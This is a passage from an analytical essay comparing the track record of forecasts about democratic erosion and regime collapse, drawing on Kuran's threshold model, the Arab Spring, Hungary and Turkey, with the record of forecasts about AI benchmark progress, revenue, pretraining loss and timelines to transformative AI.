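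These results cover questions that resolve within weeks or months, and it will take years to find out whether AI systems can forecast democratic erosion. Researchers can't speed this up by asking a current system to forecast Hungary's path from 2010, because its training data includes what Orbán did next. V-Dem's revised scores also introduce hindsight, but that problem is less serious because researchers can look up old editions of the index.

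## Why the breaks were missed

Democracy indices, structural theories, statistical models, experts and markets work in different ways, but they tended to miss the same kinds of event. People use "break" for three patterns of change, each hard to forecast for its own reasons.

### Three shapes of change

A sudden break greatly changes how a country works within days or months. Tunisia's president fled in January 2011, after 23 years in power and about a month of protests. A slow accumulation of small steps, none of which looks decisive, can change a country just as much. Sometimes the break is only a cutoff that someone applies afterwards. Freedom House moved Hungary from Free to Partly Free in a year when the country's score fell by two points, which was no more than usual under Orbán.

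If a discontinuity is a change much faster than the changes before it, only a sudden break counts as one. A gradual decline in a country's score doesn't, even if the score crosses a threshold and the country's classification changes. Discontinuities also differ from structural breaks. Another coup in a coup-prone country is a discontinuity but not a structural break, while the shift from generals to elected leaders as the main threat to democracy was a structural break that happened gradually.

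By this test, Turkey has the best claim to a discontinuity. It lost 13 Freedom House points in the decade before the 2016 coup attempt and 15 in that year alone, more than ten times its earlier pace. Hungary declined gradually, and the breakdown that V-Dem dates to 2018 is a cutoff applied to that decline. Venezuela's decline was partly abrupt, since Chávez dismissed congress suddenly in 1999, but mostly gradual after that. Polity dates the breakdown to 2006 and the Lexical Index dates it to 2008. The dates would probably match if there had been one decisive event. The capture of Maduro in 2026 was sudden, but so far it has changed the leader and not the regime.

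Forecasters can't concentrate on one pattern of democratic decline, because the older patterns still occur. FMSH's *Disruption or Erosion?* sorts declines since 1989 by how long they took and how they ended. It finds that declines have become more varied, and rejects the view that gradual declines have completely replaced sudden ones.

### Hidden preferences

Sudden breaks can surprise even the people who bring them about. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) gives examples from the Russian and Iranian revolutions. In early 1917 Lenin predicted in a talk in Switzerland that his generation would die before the revolution came, and the tsar fell within weeks. In September 1977, sixteen months before Iran's monarchy ended, a CIA study found the shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in spring 1978 that the shah would survive.

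Kuran argues that people who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, because open opposition brings punishment and support brings rewards. Pretending is uncomfortable, especially for those who most want change, but most people put up with it until enough others have spoken out. Each person therefore has a threshold, the amount of visible opposition that would make them join. People who stay silent make the opposition look weak, which keeps others silent too.

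A group of ten people shows how much can depend on one threshold. Suppose each person joins a protest once a certain number of others are already protesting:

| | Thresholds | Average | Protesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 0 |
| After | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |

In the first group nobody will go first, so no protest starts. In the second, one person has become willing to protest alone. That brings out the person with a threshold of 1, those two bring out the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten are protesting. The average threshold has barely changed, so a survey of how discontented people are would hardly have shown the difference.

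Kuran measures a society's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible shift in support minus the jump in expected support needed to start it. In one of the paper's imaginary societies, protest would start to spread only if people came to expect that more than half the country backed the opposition, and it would then reach 80%, so the potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In another, an expected share just above 20% would be enough to bring out everyone, so the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Nobody openly opposes the government in either society, so a visitor would find them equally calm.

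The theory also explains why reform can be dangerous. Before Iran's revolution, the shah relaxed repression by giving the press more freedom and allowing civilians tried in military courts to have open trials. Less repression lowers people's thresholds, so a forecaster should have read those reforms as a sign of instability rather than stability. After a revolution, people no longer hide their grievances, and many exaggerate how early they turned against the old order. Historians then find plenty of causes, which makes the event look inevitable.

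#### 1989 and the Arab Spring

Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe the year Kuran's paper appeared, and Kuran later applied the argument to them. Most West Germans did not expect the reunification that followed in October 1990, though reforms in Poland and the Soviet Union had raised their hopes. The share who expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future rose from 7% in 1983 to 23% in 1989, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*.

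The protests that spread across the Arab world in 2011 surprised specialists as much as everyone else. One of them, Gregory Gause, had argued in 2005 that Washington's authoritarian Arab allies could be counted on to stay stable. In his 2011 essay *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring*, republished by the Middle East Forum, he admitted he had been "spectacularly wrong". The field had spent years explaining why these governments lasted. It had largely stopped studying Arab armies because the regimes had been so stable since the coups of the 1950s and 1960s, and it assumed that soldiers would always stand by their rulers. In Egypt and Tunisia the army sided with the protesters, and in Libya and Yemen the armed forces split.

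But Gause also says that the regimes were clearly unpopular, which is a problem for a theory about hidden discontent. The political scientist Marc Lynch agrees in Good Authority's *Explaining the Arab uprisings* (2014), writing that by 2011 nobody in Egypt was surprised by demonstrations or by dislike of President Hosni Mubarak. Specialists had seen the protests but overestimated the regimes' ability to withstand them. Kuran's model can account for part of this, because thresholds depend on the punishment people expect as well as on what they want. Observers didn't know how many people would act on this well-known dislike, or whether soldiers would stop them.

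Historians also disagree about whether crowds brought down communism. Stephen Kotkin argues that the communist establishment mostly brought down its own system, and describes East Germany as "a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books calls that argument stridently revisionist. A bank run is a cascade of the kind Kuran describes, so the dispute is partly about whether the officials' thresholds mattered or the public's. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp objects that formal models of the East German protests lack evidence about what protesters thought. Protesters surveyed in 1990 had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. They don't sound like people who were waiting for proof that protest was safe, but by 1990 they knew they had won and may have remembered more confidence than they had felt.

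The ten-person example may exaggerate how much one person matters. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds of 100 whose members had an average threshold of 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the protests spread to nearly everyone and the rest failed, depending on small chance differences in who was present. When people acted against their threshold about 3% of the time, every protest spread to the whole crowd within 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was reached and kept the protest growing. In groups of ten, the outcome stayed hard to predict.

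A country is much larger than either group, so this seems to make revolutions more predictable. But Macy and Evtushenko also found that random behaviour sometimes set off protests in crowds that otherwise had too few people willing to start one. They suggest this could explain the Arab Spring and the Soviet collapse. Forecasters would then see fewer protests fail unexpectedly and more succeed unexpectedly.

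Kuran's theory does little to help predict which calm country will erupt. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tests the theory with computer simulations, describes such cascades as possible but rare, so evidence of hidden discontent should raise the estimated probability of one only modestly. The theory also explains little about Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary, where opponents marched openly and voted by secret ballot. In those countries, the leaders' intentions were probably harder to see than the public's.

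### Causes that change over time

Statistical models are built from the conditions that preceded past crises, so they fail when those conditions stop predicting crises or start to predict something else. The Task Force model's loss of accuracy after 2004 is the best-measured case. Gause describes a less formal one in Egypt and Tunisia, which privatised state companies, cut subsidies and grew at decent rates. The International Monetary Fund was still praising them in 2010. Some specialists expected the reforms to create new supporters for the government, as similar reforms had for the AKP in Turkey. Instead they enriched a few families, including the presidents' relatives, and both governments collapsed without the upper middle class coming out to defend them.

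Democratic erosion has changed as well. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) examines the order in which institutions weakened in 69 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. In the latest wave, checks on the executive and the quality of elections tend to weaken earlier in a decline than they used to. A warning system fitted to older declines would predict some of the damage later than it now occurs.

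However, a relationship that fails on new data may never have been real, and luck probably helped the Task Force model in its first test. Anyone whose model fails can use changing causes as an excuse. The distinction matters because forecasters should give old data less weight if causes change, but need more data and fewer variables if the model mistook noise for a pattern. Discarding old data does more harm when events are rare, and the Task Force had only 21 onsets to learn from in 1995–2004. It would also remove most of the evidence about coups, which still happen.

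### Rulers who learn what sets off alarms

Governments, unlike the weather, can read forecasts and respond to them. The legal scholar Ozan Varol argues in *Stealth Authoritarianism* that would-be autocrats changed their methods after the Cold War, when open repression began to bring international penalties. They increasingly used the kinds of laws and legal institutions that democracies have, which made repression look legitimate and made it harder to detect. Warning signs that worked for earlier rulers may then fail for later ones who know about them.

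A ruler also has several routes to power. *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* (Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capturing the legislature, using popular votes to override other institutions, and power grabs by the executive. It adds a fourth route, collusion among elites, which need not concentrate power in one leader. Orbán's use of a two-thirds majority fits the legislative route. Chávez relied heavily on popular votes, and Erdoğan combined emergency powers with a referendum. A warning system that looked for emergency decrees would have flagged Turkey in 2016 but not Hungary in 2010.

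Governments learn from revolutions too. Lynch reports that the Arab regimes that survived the first months of 2011 adapted quickly, and that the Gulf monarchies worked to prop up their allies. Kuran argues that revolutionary governments often turn on their own supporters because they have just seen how fast a regime's support can vanish.

There is less evidence that rulers deliberately keep their moves small enough to avoid raising alarm. A leader who moves slowly may lack the votes or the judges to move faster. Orbán had the votes, and replaced the constitution within two years of taking office, which isn't what we'd expect from someone trying to avoid attention. *Democracy in Trouble* pairs countries where elected leaders dismantled democracy with similar ones where it survived. In both groups, leaders often targeted the media, civil society and the courts. Where democracy survived, those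 leaders had made serious blunders and lost office.

That comparison also has a hindsight problem, because a failed gamble is easy to call a blunder. But Hungary suggests rulers do miscalculate. Fidesz designed an electoral system that rewards the largest party, and in 2026 that system gave Tisza the two-thirds majority needed to undo Fidesz's work.

### Small legal steps that add up

Suppose the opposition has an even chance of winning the next election, and the government passes ten measures that each reduce the odds by a tenth. The first lowers the opposition's chance from 50% to about 47%, a drop too small for a poll to detect. After all ten, the chance is 26%. Someone who judged each measure separately could correctly call every one minor.

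Real measures can compound faster, because one step may remove an obstacle to the next. A government that has packed the constitutional court can pass laws that the old judges would have struck down. In *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (2023), Luo and Przeworski ask why people don't resist such steps before they add up to a catastrophe that harms them. Haggard and Kaufman's study of sixteen cases, *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021), gives part of the answer. Incremental abuses divide and disorient the opposition, because its members disagree about which abuse justifies a fight.

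Sato and colleagues compared 31 indicators of democracy in pairs to see which tended to decline first. Checks by parliaments, courts and other state bodies usually declined first, followed by the media and civil society, and then elections. Forecasters who rely on election results therefore tend to notice erosion late.

Their results also suggest that analysts could have raised the alarm earlier. Declines that began with weaker oversight of the executive, weaker investigative powers for the legislature, or a less independent election authority typically ended in the breakdown of democracy. But the overall order of steps barely differed between the democracies that broke down and those that survived, so most early steps are little help in predicting how a decline will end. All 69 cases had also already become large enough to count as declines. To know how alarming a weakened election authority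 is, we'd also need to count the countries where that happened and no such decline followed. Governments often appoint friendly judges or adjust electoral rules, and an analyst who raised the alarm each time would mostly be wrong.

### What fifty quiet questions can show

Forecasters could correct these errors quickly if their scores showed them, but scores on rare events show very little. Suppose two forecasters answer 50 independent questions about whether a regime will break down. One says 2% every time and the other says 6%. If the true chance is 2%, the probability of seeing no breakdowns is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If it is 6%, the probability is 0.94⁵⁰, or 4.5%. Seeing no breakdowns therefore favours the 2% forecaster by 8 to 1. That is fairly good evidence but not proof, even though one forecast is three times the other.

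The Brier score can't reliably identify the better forecaster from 50 events. Suppose one forecaster gives each event a 2% chance, another gives each a 6% chance, and 6% is correct. The 2% forecaster scores better if none or one of the events happens, which has a 19% chance, and the two tie if exactly two happen, which has a 23% chance. The 6% forecaster scores better only 58% of the time.

Those figures assume that the events are independent. Suppose the 50 questions cover ten groups of five neighbouring countries, and that in each group either every regime falls or none does. The probability that no regime falls is then 82% if each regime's true chance of falling is 2%, and 54% if it is 6%. Fifty questions without an event favour the lower estimate by only 1.5 to 1, because they contain about as much information as ten independent questions.

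Political upheavals come in waves, though they are not perfectly dependent on one another. Gause thinks specialists had underestimated how strongly Arabs still identified with one another across borders. Few expected protests in one Arab country to set off protests in others, and Iran's protest movement in 2009 had not spread to Arab countries. In 2011 the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya fell, while those of Yemen and Syria faced uprisings. Even if each of the five had an independent 5% risk of falling that year, the chance that three or more would fall was about 1 in 860.

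Forecasters who always predict the status quo do very well until such a year. By the end of 2010, the rulers or ruling families of those five countries had been in power for a combined 165 years. A forecaster who predicted every year that each would survive would have been right about 165 times, then wrong three times within twelve months. Anyone who had warned of a revolution in Egypt every year since 1981 would have looked foolish for almost 30 years.

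This affects what forecasters learn as well as how others judge them. Lynch recalls that many Middle East specialists spent the 1990s and early 2000s writing about democratic transitions that never came, and that a 2006 review criticised them harshly for it. Lynch suggests that they then became cautious, which was a reasonable response to the evidence but left them poorly prepared for the Arab uprisings of 2011.

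### Which misses were avoidable

Better methods could probably have reduced the misses in cases where the damage built up slowly. Freedom House described the damage in Hungary as early as its 2010 assessment, so the information was public. Separate forecasts for the courts, the media and elections would have shown the danger while the overall rating stayed the same. They could also have helped in Venezuela after the supreme court was packed in 2004, and in Turkey after the 2010 referendum. Misses that depend on a category cutoff chosen afterwards are even easier to avoid, because forecasters can predict the underlying score instead. Forecasters could also have avoided some of the exaggeration in the American warnings of 2020 to 2024 by checking how often threats like the ones they listed had come true.

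The timing of sudden breaks is harder to forecast. Nobody could reasonably have forecast that a Tunisian fruit vendor would set himself on fire in December 2010, or that protests would follow across the region. The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey and the American raid on Caracas both depended on secrecy. In *Explaining the Unexpected*, Howard and Walters (2014) accept that scholars can't be expected to predict revolutions, but they blame the field for focusing so much on whether countries were becoming democracies that it was ill-prepared to explain the uprisings of 1989 and 2011.

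Specialists were better at predicting what would happen once an uprising began. *Unrest in the Arab World* notes that many of them did not expect Syria or Libya to replace their leaders as smoothly as Tunisia and Egypt had. In 2011 Gause wrote that Bashar al-Assad would probably keep power if the minorities who supplied many of Syria's officers stayed loyal, and Assad lasted until December 2024. These forecasts rely on lasting facts, such as who commands the army, and don't require predicting when protests will start.

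Specialists could also have avoided treating the Arab regimes as nearly certain to survive. A good forecast in December 2010 might have given Mubarak a 5% chance of falling within a year, instead of 1%. Its Brier score would still have been terrible, at 0.90 instead of 0.98, but a foreign ministry that trusted the forecast would have had reason to prepare for Egypt without him.

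## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

AI forecasts are in one way easier to grade than forecasts of democratic erosion, because developers usually publish their systems' test scores. Forecasters looking several years ahead have mostly underestimated what AI systems would be able to do. One-year forecasts have been much more accurate, with errors in both directions.

### The 2022 tournament

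Between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject specialists about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with the outcomes, including these four on AI:

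| Result that AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

(The percentages are the probabilities each group had given to the result.)

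If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question whose answer was yes, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the specialists' is 0.58, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. That comparison is a little harsh, because strong AI results sometimes surprise even a well-calibrated forecaster. Such a forecaster would give results at least this good an average probability of about 50% and would score about 0.33, which is still much better than either group's score.

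If the four results were independent, a calibrated forecaster who gave each one a probability of 20% or less would see all four happen at most about once in 600 times. They weren't independent, because the same advances in language models raised every score. The forecasts in the table are therefore closer to one large miss than to four separate ones, much like the failure to forecast the Arab uprisings.

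The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively. The specialists were further off on both, perhaps because they expect more from the technologies they study, which would also explain why they did better on AI.

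The institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, also finds that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Decades earlier, Tetlock's experts had also been less accurate than rules that extended the trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

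So far, accuracy on short-range questions hasn't shown whose long-range forecasts to trust, though the institute had hoped it would. The most and least accurate participants held similar views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so a reader can't use the 2025 results to choose between an optimist and a pessimist about AI.

### One year ahead

A later survey asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were fairly new to the field and expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the outcomes.

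| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
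| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

(OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the starting values to 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench while the survey was open.)

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, while those for the other benchmarks were too high for some and too low for others. The forecasters overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three and underestimated the companies' revenue by nearly half. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave them a starting figure that was several months old. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew about 4.8-fold from its true starting level.

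The survey's forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in three areas. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for the ability of models to act autonomously. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% for each. The forecasters seem to have mainly underestimated how much a model could help someone with basic training make a weapon.

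People who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on these questions than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone can forecast next year's test scores well and still be wrong about what that progress will lead to.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that nearly all the forecasts were of much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies implied when they said superintelligence was imminent.

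One event that experts were asked to forecast has already happened. In August and September 2025, the institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance that this would happen by 2040. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a LessWrong commentator mentions in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026).

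A forecast of 60% for an event that happened gets a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable, but when the deadline is distant, that score can hide a large error about speed. The timing of the solution was much more surprising than the solution itself. If the experts' 60% reflected a constant yearly chance over about 15 years, that yearly chance would be 6%, and the chance of a solution by late November 2026 would be about 7%. Most of them probably expected the yearly chance to rise over time, which makes the implied chance of such an early solution even lower.

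Nobody appears to have published a formal scoring of the panel's forecasts yet, and the medians may again turn out too low. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute compares its panel's low median forecasts with the underestimates of 2022. But the panelists disagree widely, and the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on a hard programming test by 2030.

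Some of the questions will be difficult to grade. One asked respondents to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that respondents could not reject all three. The institute also corrected its report of one question after critics found an error, according to the discussion under its post *Introducing LEAP*. In the eighth wave, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. Comparing the two sets of answers will show how opinions have changed, but nobody will be able to judge their accuracy until much later.

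### Scenarios with dates

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In a note added that November, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their median estimates were somewhat later, so the title was not a firm prediction.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, and AI sped up research less than the scenario had depicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above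 the predicted $18 billion.

The 65% comes from averaging the categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power. There is a good case for either weighting. It would have been better to choose one in April 2025, before anyone knew which would make the forecast look more accurate.

Other forecasts of fast progress in 2025 failed too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonable arguments that by August AI systems would be able to do software tasks that take a person eight hours, succeeding half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports that this did not happen. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, showed the length of task that AI could manage doubling about every 135 days. This was faster than the historical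 rate of about every 210 days, but the expected jump did not occur. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, task lengths were later growing about tenfold a year, so the forecast may have been early rather than fundamentally mistaken.

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has a longer record. Each edition makes about ten predictions, which are graded a year later. By the report's own count, 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The predictions carry no probabilities, so we can't tell whether 33 hits is a good result. It would be very good if each prediction had a one-in-three chance of coming true.

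Full lists like this one are rare. Before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo was best known for a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the scenario's date could mistake it for a somewhat garbled history of the following four years. That is impressive, but people remember the scenario, like Kornai's early warning about Hungary, because it proved largely accurate.

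### Which way the errors run

The 2022 forecasters underestimated how much capabilities would advance in three years, and the 2025 forecasters underestimated revenue one year ahead. Forecasts overestimated how fast public concern and company valuations would rise, and how much AI would speed up research in 2025. The prediction-market forecasts that Gilead and colleagues analysed also overestimated the chances of technological events. This is consistent with the 2022 results, because a trader can overestimate the chance of a particular event before a deadline while underestimating the general pace of progress.

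Forecasters of both AI progress and democratic erosion have overestimated the likelihood of particular consequences and underestimated the overall change. Bright Line Watch's experts, for example, put the risk of particular bad events too high, but their own rating of American democracy fell faster than they had expected.

The safe prediction for regimes is that nothing will change, but for AI it is that the trend will continue, which works well until the trend changes. Someone who said in 2022 that AI would stop improving would have been wrong on all four questions in the first table.

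### The change in pretraining loss

One trend did change in 2026. A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", then do the same for every other token:

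loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of the correct token)

In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' loss, which it calls log-perplexity. The loss falls as a model gives correct tokens a higher probability, and a model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the best recent models. This means the typical chance given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants AI developers to use log-perplexity as a shared basis for safety standards.

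*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two connected straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

The faster fall in loss doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. AI overtook the 2022 forecasts during those years, so anyone watching only loss would have thought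 that progress had stalled. Two broader indices of capability, ECI and MCI, don't show the 2026 break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch, which is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing many tokens.

The break could also be partly an accident of measurement, as the researcher Toby Ord has suggested, and OpenAI admits that it measured loss on a small amount of text. Thirteen models are also not many for estimating two slopes and the date they meet. gw offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. If so, part of the fast decline is catching up, and it should slow again.

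Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast of this change, and outsiders could hardly have made one because OpenAI kept the numbers private. Raschka had argued in 2025 that pretraining was not reaching a plateau. He was right about the direction but did not forecast the rate. According to Cotra and colleagues, standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power, would have suggested a slowdown. Even a correct forecast of the loss would not have shown what the models could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

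Kokotajlo's group did forecast a related quantity, how much AI speeds up AI progress. After a separate METR report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The new estimate also put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario they had graded in early 2026 as too fast. On this measure, the original scenario was closer to the new estimate than the revised model was.

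But the 1.7 is an estimate that assumes AI caused most of the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another explanation: OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the 2024 acceleration on three of four measures. If nostalgebraist is right, each company sped up once, and forecasters shouldn't expect repeated speed-ups.

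### Where expectations stand

Kokotajlo and his colleagues pushed back their expected dates during 2025, then brought them forward in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in August, moved the dates only slightly earlier. In November all of the group's forecasters said that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

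More sceptical writers often doubt that test scores show how useful AI is. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey of 2025 forecasts largely supports this, though the unexpectedly high revenue is evidence against it.

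Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that human-level AI is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI, so another year of high scores would do little to settle their disagreement.

The AI Futures Project's forecast has a deadline, but a miss would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose we take the group's estimate of the chance of AI that outperforms experts before 2028 to be 50%, and a sceptic's to be 5%. If such AI arrives in time, the evidence favours the group by 10 to 1, whereas a miss favours the sceptic by only 1.9 to 1.

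## How far the comparison with transformative AI holds

It is tempting to judge forecasts of transformative AI by the longer record of forecasts about regimes. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Regime forecasters had hundreds of past cases and decades of practice, but they still couldn't say when a break would come.
2. They failed for general reasons, such as hidden information and causes that change over time, which have little to do with politics in particular.
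3. Those reasons apply at least as strongly to transformative AI.
4. So nobody should be confident about when transformative AI will arrive, whether they expect it next year or not this century.

The first premise is true of timing but leaves out what the forecasters did well. The Task Force model, at least in its first test, and Bright Line Watch's experts were good at ranking cases by risk. But a ranking needs many cases to compare. Transformative AI would happen once, to the whole world, so it calls for skill at timing, which regime forecasters mostly lacked. (A forecaster could still rank jobs or abilities by how soon AI will master them.)

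Research on democratic erosion also addresses different questions, such as which countries are in danger or whether erosion has become more common over a decade. The answers seem unlikely to help someone forecast a change in the whole system over a century. They also come from a period when governments depended on human workers and soldiers, and widespread automation could end that dependence. A partial reply is that we need this research only as evidence of how forecasters go wrong, not as a source of numerical forecasts about AI.

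The second premise is half right. Political forecasters have to judge what people want, which is unusually hard to measure, while extrapolating AI test scores doesn't require judging what people want. In Democracy Paradox's *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), Svolik says researchers are "badly mismeasuring" how much people care about democracy, since a voter can rate it 10 out of 10 and then vote for Orbán.

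The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that AI's technical progress is more predictable than its social effects. They cite Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", calling its technical predictions eerily accurate but saying that its social predictions mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Transformative AI is by definition a change in the economy and society, so forecasting it involves both technical and social predictions.

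The third premise depends on which feature we compare.

| | Regime change and erosion | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Hundreds | None, only loose analogies such as the industrial revolution |
| Visibility of the driving forces | Laws and institutions are public, but intentions are not | Many test scores are public, but companies' unreleased models and internal measurements are not |
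| Strategic behaviour | Rulers hide their plans and adapt to warnings | Companies and governments may speed up or slow down because of forecasts |
| Clarity of the event | Good for coups, poor for erosion | Poor, and confirmation could take years |
| Speed of feedback | Yearly scores, few breaks | New test scores within months, but nothing on the transformation itself until it begins |

Transformative AI is harder to forecast than regime change because it has no precedents and is difficult to define. Narayanan and Kapoor think we might not know whether artificial general intelligence existed, even afterwards. The fast feedback in AI is an advantage if test scores are informative about the transformation, which Erdil and Lifland dispute.

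Forecasts can change the outcome in both fields. Tom Ginsburg argues in *The Value of "Tyrannophobia"* (2022) that fear of tyranny can help a democracy survive. Some warnings that look like false alarms may therefore have worked. A forecast of transformative AI could persuade a government to slow development, or persuade investors to fund more of it.

The political record is still a good reason to distrust confident dates for transformative AI, but it doesn't provide a probability to use instead.

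### Base rates, and the trouble with Hungary

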